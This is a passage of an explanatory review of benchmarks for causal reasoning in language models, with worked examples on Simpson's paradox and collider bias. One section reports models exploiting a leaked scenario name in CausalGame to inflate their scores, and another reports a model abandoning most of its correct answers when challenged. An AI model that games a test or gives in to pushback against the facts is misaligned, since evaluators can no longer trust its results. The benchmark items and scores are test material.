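If r is the share of answers that were right at first, b the share of right answers the model abandoned and g the share of wrong answers it corrected, the share right at the end is r(1 − b) + (1 − r)g. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this is 0.967 · 0.248 + 0.033 · 1, or 27.3%. It corrected all its wrong answers, but there were only about ten, and a model that gave in to every challenge would have done the same. GPT-3.5 finished first mainly because it had many mistakes to correct.

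Models can also recognise a trap and still fall into it. In 1,000 other cases, five older models named the trap 77% to 91% of the time, but in about half of all cases they named it and then gave a final answer that didn't take it into account. For example, GPT-4o acknowledged that national wealth explains why countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, but still concluded that the evidence weakly supported "a positive relationship". The two are positively correlated, so a grader has to decide whether the model meant a causal relationship.

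For counterfactuals, the model labels each claim valid, invalid or conditional, where "conditional" means that the story doesn't settle it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 56% of 200 cases right and GPT-3.5 got 54.5%. But GPT-3.5 invented causal mechanisms in 27.5% of cases, compared with 8% for Claude. Claude more often called a claim conditional when the story did settle it (10% against 3%).

Some of the benchmark's labels are debatable. It labels "striking the match caused it to light" as valid, but labels the claim that printing money to cover deficits caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s as invalid because the story includes no comparison with other policies. The story about the match includes no comparison either, and in both cases the reader relies on a well-understood mechanism. All six models tested accepted the hyperinflation claim, which Geng and colleagues count as a universal failure.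 Of the 42 cases in which at least four of the six models were marked wrong, 33 were about history. A tester should have historians check the labels on those cases before blaming the models.

### Can a model learn causes from text?

According to Roy and Parbhoo, Zečević and colleagues argued in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that language models repeat causal facts from their training data instead of inferring causes. GPT-4o's trouble with unusual stories supports a moderate version of this claim. Roy and Parbhoo argue for a much stronger claim, that the usual ways of training and prompting models cannot produce reliable causal discovery.

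Their proof treats a model as a rule that represents each text as a point in a mathematical space and computes a score from it with weights of limited size. If two texts are nearly identical, their scores can differ by at most

Bκ√(2δ)

where B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the representations, and δ measures how far apart the texts are. With B and κ both equal to 1, a δ of 0.02 allows a difference of 0.2, and a δ of 0.0002 allows only 0.02. Descriptions of large causal graphs can differ in just a few words, so the model would eventually be unable to tell them apart.

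The inequality is sound, but it has very little to do with causes. Two long sums that differ in one digit are also nearly identical texts with different answers, so if the limit applied to real models, it would affect arithmetic just as much. The proof also assumes that training leaves the model's internal representations almost unchanged, which need not be true of large models.

The proof is also not about passive learning, because the same limit would apply to a rule of this kind trained on the results of experiments. The PC algorithm performs no experiments, yet it solves every Corr2Cause problem because its output defines the right answers.

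A passive learner, whether a language model or a statistician, cannot tell A → C → B from A ← C → B using correlations alone, because both graphs produce the same pattern of correlations. Roy and Parbhoo mistakenly describe the two graphs as distinguishable in principle.

The proposed remedy is to ask a model many small questions, such as whether B would change if someone set A, while a separate program updates the probability of each candidate graph. This raised GLM-5.1's score from 34.2 to 93.2. But the procedure never actually sets a variable, and the model still has only the listed correlations to reason from. The gain suggests that smaller questions help, as they did when the PC algorithm was split into four prompts, but it doesn't show that a model needs to experiment.

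Text can also report the results of interventions. For example, an article might report that doctors assigned the tablets by lottery and that 12% of each group developed diabetes. A reader then learns the result of an intervention without having carried it out. Most doctors know what most drugs do in this way. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what follows from observed frequencies, but a corpus full of trial reports also contains experimental results. Such a corpus still covers only the experiments that people ran and wrote about, and knowing their results doesn't teach a model to reason about new variables.

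Practice problems may teach models some causal reasoning, at least when the text spells out the whole causal structure. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on questions about causal graphs with ten variables and rewarded correct answers. Models with at least 7 billion weights made fewer errors in their derivations, such as confusing an intervention with an observation. They also did better on levels of question they hadn't trained on than models trained to give the answer directly. A model with 3 billion weights did not learn to reason this way, and counterfactual questions remained hard at every size.

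### Do wrong population rates undermine causal answers?

Plečko and colleagues also doubt models' causal answers, in their case because models did badly on their benchmark of US population rates. Even a model with the right causal assumptions needs the right frequencies to calculate an effect. If its frequencies differ from the true ones, they argue, there are "no guarantees" for its answers about interventions or counterfactuals.

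Taken literally, this would rule out almost all of epidemiology, because every survey estimate differs at least slightly from the truth. The size of the error matters. Suppose a treatment has no confounders, and an illness affects 30% of treated people and 10% of untreated people. A model that estimates these rates at 40% and 15% overstates the effect as 25 percentage points instead of 20, but gets the direction right. If neither rate is off by more than e, the model will get the direction right as long as the true difference is greater than 2e. Errors of up to 9 points in each rate therefore can't reverse the conclusion when the true difference is 20 points, but errors of 2 points can when it is 3 points.

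Some causal conclusions can be drawn without knowing any rates. If a causal diagram is correct and no chain of arrows leads from the tablets to diabetes, stopping the tablets won't change the risk, however common diabetes is. Plečko and colleagues are wrong to suggest that nothing about interventions follows without rates. A model can also warn the patient that her high blood pressure may explain the link without knowing how many people have either condition.

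The argument is strongest for numbers. A model needs accurate rates to tell the patient that her risk would fall by 16 points, and its memory is an unreliable source for them. But if she or her doctor supplies the data, the model does not have to recall the rates, and a tester can check how it uses the data.

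## Testing causal conclusions drawn from data

Suppose the patient's doctor uploads the records of several thousand people and asks a model how much the tablets change the risk of diabetes. The model can now calculate rates from the records instead of recalling them, but it still has to choose a strategy, specify it and compute the estimate. The strategy might be to compare people on the tablets with similar people who don't take them. Specifying it means naming the variables that make two people similar. Checking the code may reveal an error in the computation, but an error in the specification is harder to catch because the code still runs and returns a precise estimate of something other than the tablets' effect.

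### Adjusting for a common cause

A well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones shows how much depends on the specification:

| Successful treatments | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |
| Adjusted for stone size | 83% | 78% |

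Treatment A did better for both small and large stones, yet B did better overall. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happened because three quarters of the patients on A had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with fewer than a quarter of those on B.

To adjust for stone size s, the analyst calculates how each treatment would have done if all 700 patients had received it:

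P(success | do(A)) = Σₛ P(success | A, s) · P(s)

Small stones make up 51% of the total, so A's adjusted rate is 0.93 · 0.51 + 0.73 · 0.49, or 83%. The same calculation gives 78% for B. These figures are the effects of the treatments only if stone size is the only common cause of treatment and success. If younger patients also tended to receive A, the analyst would have to adjust for age too.

### Adjusting for a common effect

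It might seem safest to adjust for everything in the dataset, but that can create an association where there was none. In this invented example, a lottery gives a drug to 500 of 1,000 people. The drug has no effect on asthma, which 20% of each group develop. Both asthma and the drug's side effects can put people in hospital:

| People with asthma | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 80 of 280 (29%) | 50 of 90 (56%) |
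| Not in hospital | 20 of 220 (9%) | 50 of 410 (12%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Adjusted for hospital stay | 16% | 28% |

The drug's side effects can't be what put non-users in hospital, so hospital patients who don't take the drug are more likely to have asthma than those who do. Adjusting for hospital stays therefore makes a useless drug look protective. Using only hospital records would distort the comparison in the same way.

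The same formula corrects the comparison in one example and distorts it in the other, because stone size affects the choice of treatment, whereas a hospital stay is a result of the drug. A reader can't detect this difference from the numbers alone. If the rows of the kidney-stone table recorded bleeding caused by the treatment instead of stone size, and the two groups had been alike at the start, the unadjusted comparison would be the right one and B would be the better treatment.

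### Answering directly or with code

CausalPitfalls, the benchmark from *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, includes both problems. In one simulated dataset, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. In another, two unrelated diseases both lead to hospital admission. The benchmark covers 15 kinds of problem, including effects that work through intermediate causes, the direction of cause and effect, and results that may not carry over to another population.

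Each problem has five datasets of more than 500 records and a question written at five levels of difficulty. The easiest version of the question on Simpson's paradox names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The hardest version asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

Ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered in two ways: directly from the raw data, and by writing code and interpreting its output. This selection shows the percentage of available points they earned:

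| Model | All problems: direct | All problems: code | Confounding and selection: direct | Confounding and selection: code | Hardest questions: direct | Hardest questions: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41 | 43 | 41 | 62 | 18 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 37 | 17 | 47 | 8 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24 | 32 | 20 | 37 | 8 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 29 | 19 | 33 | 8 | 18 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 8 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

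The paper's results don't support its claim that code brings substantial gains on every kind of task. With code, o4-mini gained 21 points on confounding and selection but lost 10 on problems about causal structure and 8 on those about intermediate causes. Mistral 7B did worse overall because its code often failed. Code is most useful where the answer depends mostly on counting within groups, as in Simpson's paradox.

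Hints made a large difference even with code. GPT-4.1 earned 58% of the points on the easiest questions and 20% on the hardest, which suggests it could often carry out an adjustment but was much worse at choosing the right one. The grading may exaggerate this drop. The easiest question on Simpson's paradox asks for adjusted rates with confidence intervals, while the hardest doesn't mention them, so a model could lose points for leaving out things the question didn't ask for.

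A smaller experiment shows that models may not use the data. The researchers simulated data on a drink that was either good or bad for health and named it "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and effect. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, and only comparing all four reveals that its answers didn't depend on the data.

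### The right strategy with the wrong details

Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, score the specification separately from the estimate. They collected 174 questions on 139 real datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each one, a model has to name the strategy, the treatment, the outcome, the variables to adjust for and the exact type of effect, and then give an estimate with its standard error. GPT-5.3, which could run Python code, chose the right strategy for 81% of the questions but got every part of the specification right for only 38%:

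| Strategy | What it compares | Questions | Right strategy | Fully right | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Changes over time in treated and untreated groups | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | People just above and just below a cutoff | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Adjustment for recorded variables | Treated and untreated people who are otherwise alike | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |
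| Instrumental variable | People whom some outside factor pushed towards or away from the treatment | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |

The remaining question concerned a randomised trial, and GPT-5.3 answered it correctly.

Some of the errors would change an analyst's conclusions. In 42 cases, GPT-5.3 left out variables it needed to adjust for, and in 10 it included variables it should have left out, such as consequences of the treatment. One question was whether growing up with sisters affects men's views on gender roles. The original study used the sex of the next-younger sibling as its instrument because that sibling's sex is close to random. GPT-5.3 identified the right treatment and outcome but didn't use the instrument.

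Other errors are less serious. In 28 of the 44 discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 called the result a "local" average effect where the answer key calls it a "conditional" one. Economists often describe effects at a cutoff as local, and the name alone doesn't change the estimate. If those 28 specifications had no other errors, accepting "local" would raise the share of correct specifications from 38% to 54%.

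The low score for adjustment also comes largely from a single repeated mistake. In 24 questions about one programme of home visits to children, GPT-5.3 treated the data as a randomised trial, although the descriptions did not state that the visits were randomly assigned. These errors are less informative than 24 unrelated ones would be.

About 83% of the estimates fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval, but far fewer of the specifications were fully correct. An incorrect specification can therefore still lead to an acceptable estimate, partly because some errors hardly affect the result and partly because a wide interval is easy to hit. However, the estimates could still be far off, with a median error of 50% on instrumental-variable questions.

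### Recognising that the data cannot answer

Sometimes no specification works, and the right response is to decline to give an estimate. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests this with simulated data and stories that describe the causes. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Subsoil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. Without further assumptions, the average effect of irrigation can't be calculated from these data.

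The models don't receive the equations that generated the data or the values of unmeasured causes such as permeability. In harder versions, noisy measurements replace some other variables, and the models receive the true values for only a few records. The models can analyse the data with code but can't run experiments.

Twelve models took a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a harder one of 200, three times each. The table shows five of them. The first two columns of results cover tasks marked simply right or wrong, including decisions to decline. The last two show the median error of numerical answers, scaled to make different quantities comparable:

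| Model | Passed, realistic exam | Passed, hard exam | Error, realistic exam | Error, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 73% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 69% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 47% | 0.27 | 1.02 |

Claude Fable 5.1's result on the realistic exam includes refusals by its provider's safety system. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues left out scenes that had triggered such a refusal in a trial run.

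All twelve models worked out the causal structure from the story almost perfectly. They differed more in judging whether the data could answer the question. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be calculated when it couldn't. Models usually made this error because the story contained an instrument, such as the subsidy. Even models that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

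The models also overstated their precision. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the interval was centred in the right place but too narrow. GPT-6 Astra passed the largest share of right-or-wrong tasks on the hard exam but came fourth overall because its intervals were weak.

The leaderboards contain only language models, so they give no baseline for how hard the estimates are. A standard statistical program given the correct causal graph would provide one. If its errors were as large as a language model's, noise in the data could explain the model's errors.

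### Letting the model run experiments

A model that can set a variable itself doesn't have to adjust for whatever normally influences that variable. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets models do this in a simulated drone-design game. The model divides protection among seven parts, such as the engine, wings and antenna, to maximise the share of drones that survive a mission. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten test flights before it submits a final design, which the game tests on 1,000 drones.

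The model isn't given the equations that determine survival, and it can inspect damage only on drones that return. In one group of scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. Most returning drones therefore have broken antennas, which could lead the model to strengthen the antenna, although a weak one is better. In another group, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both the drones' altitude and whether they fail, so altitude appears to matter more than it does.

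Chen and colleagues tested 30 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 14 scenarios:

| Source of the final design | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Best possible design, calculated from the equations | 78–85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 30 models | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort | 67.8% |
| Language models that analysed ten random test flights | 57.5% |
| Same high protection for every part | 52.7% |
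| Random design | 52.0% |
| Starting design, unchanged | 49.0% |

The best models clearly beat the baselines, but it is hard to interpret how far they fell short of the best possible design. The models didn't know the equations, and their tests were small. With 20 drones per flight, the measured survival rate of a design whose true rate is 70% will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, so a model can easily mistake a good design for a bad one. None of the baselines used the results of earlier flights to choose the next one. An ordinary search program that did so would give a better idea of how much a model could have achieved with 200 drones.

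Letting the models experiment didn't cancel out the effect of misleading records. With records skewed by selection, designs survived 63.8% of the time when the models could experiment over several turns and 65.4% when they had to answer in one. With balanced records, survival rose to about 72.5% in both cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that early biased observations led the models to choose uninformative tests. In about 10% of sessions on the antenna scenarios, the model tried a weak antenna, which was the right choice, but then submitted a stronger one.

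Few models explained the hidden mechanism, and between 87% and 92% of sessions scored zero on each of the three criteria for causal reasoning. These criteria are harsh, since a model could establish by experiment that weak antennas improve survival without guessing that radio signals are the reason. But good explanations were associated with more reliable designs. Among designs that had survived 75% to 85% of the time in testing, those with a correct causal explanation did 3 percentage points better in the final trial than in testing, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

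Tools also let the models cheat in an early version, where the software revealed each scenario's internal name and 13 models repeated that name in their reports. Survival in those trials was 18.5 percentage points higher on average than after Chen and colleagues removed the leak. GLM-5.1 reached 94%, which is above the calculated maximum, so either the leak gave the model more than a name or one of the figures is wrong. The results in the table come from the corrected version.

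### Separating the choice of experiments from the analysis

When a model fails in an interactive test, it may have run the wrong experiments or misread their results. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests only how well models interpret results, by giving them the results of finished experiments. The models can't run new experiments or use code. Each problem involves variables that are either on or off and follow hidden logical rules, such as "Y is on whenever R is off". The model has to write a rule for every variable that depends on others. A program checks whether the rules reproduce the results the model saw and predict those of new experiments.

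Batzoglou tested nine models and two conventional programs. One program searches directly for rules that fit, and the other uses bnlearn, a statistics package, to propose which variables influence each other before it fits the rules. In some problems, the prompt also gives an order in which no variable depends on a later one:

| System | Order given: fits all results | Order given: also predicts all new results | No order: fits all results | No order: also predicts all new results |
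|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 34% | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 29% | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 26% | 18% | 12% |
| Direct search | 98% | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| bnlearn with rule fitting | 99.6% | 60% | 99.6% | 62% |

When the models also had to work out which variables depended on no others, GPT-5.4 found rules that fitted all the results for 8% of problems, while the direct search did so for 95%.

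The conventional programs often fitted all the results they were given but failed on new experiments, because several sets of rules can fit the same results. Batzoglou therefore added results to 100 of the problems until his searches found no competing set. After that, whenever a language model's rules fitted the results, they also correctly predicted all the new experiments. The models' remaining difficulty was finding rules that fitted at all. Letting the models use code would probably help considerably, since they could write their own search programs, but Batzoglou did not test this.

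Tools such as code remove some calculation errors, but the model must still decide which experiments to run and when the evidence is sufficient. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests these decisions by having models investigate randomly generated causal systems. Stopping too early was a major weakness, and making models check their conclusions for consistency reduced it. Combining observation with experiments helped models recover the causal structure, but even strong models struggled when they had only experiments.

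A model can make accurate predictions and still misidentify causal links. When GPT-5.2 had only observations of six variables, it completed 92% of the prediction tasks, but its F1 score for identifying causal links was just 0.471. A tester therefore also has to check how well a model predicts the effects of interventions.

### Simulated data and single accepted answers

Simulation gives the tester a known causal structure, but the stories in CausalDS also make the analysis easier by describing all the relevant causes, including the unmeasured ones. A doctor with a table of patient records can't be sure of knowing every relevant cause. A model could do well on these stories and still fail to check whether something important is missing from real records.

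Real datasets include that uncertainty, but their reference answers then depend on judgement. Sawarni and colleagues count one specification per question as correct and acknowledge that others may be defensible. When a question comes from a published study, the paper may also have been in the model's training data, so the model may reproduce the study's design from memory.

The irrigation story shows how a single accepted answer can penalise a good analyst. If the subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, and never discourages anyone from irrigating, it can serve as an instrument to estimate irrigation's effect on erosion at farms that irrigated because of the subsidy. Sawarni and colleagues would count this as a valid strategy for estimating that narrower effect. Leban and colleagues ask about the average effect on all farms, for which the right response is to decline. The most useful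 reply would explain both points, but a scoring program that expects either a number or a refusal cannot give it credit. A tester can avoid this by asking the model to state its assumptions and the group its estimate applies to, then checking whether the estimate follows from them.

The paired test for biased samples can be adapted to the specification step, using a table like the kidney-stone one but with invented treatments. In one version, the rows group patients by a condition that influenced the choice of treatment. In the other, a lottery decided the treatment, and the rows group patients by a complication that the treatment caused. The model should adjust for the row variable only in the first version, so it should recommend a different treatment in each version.
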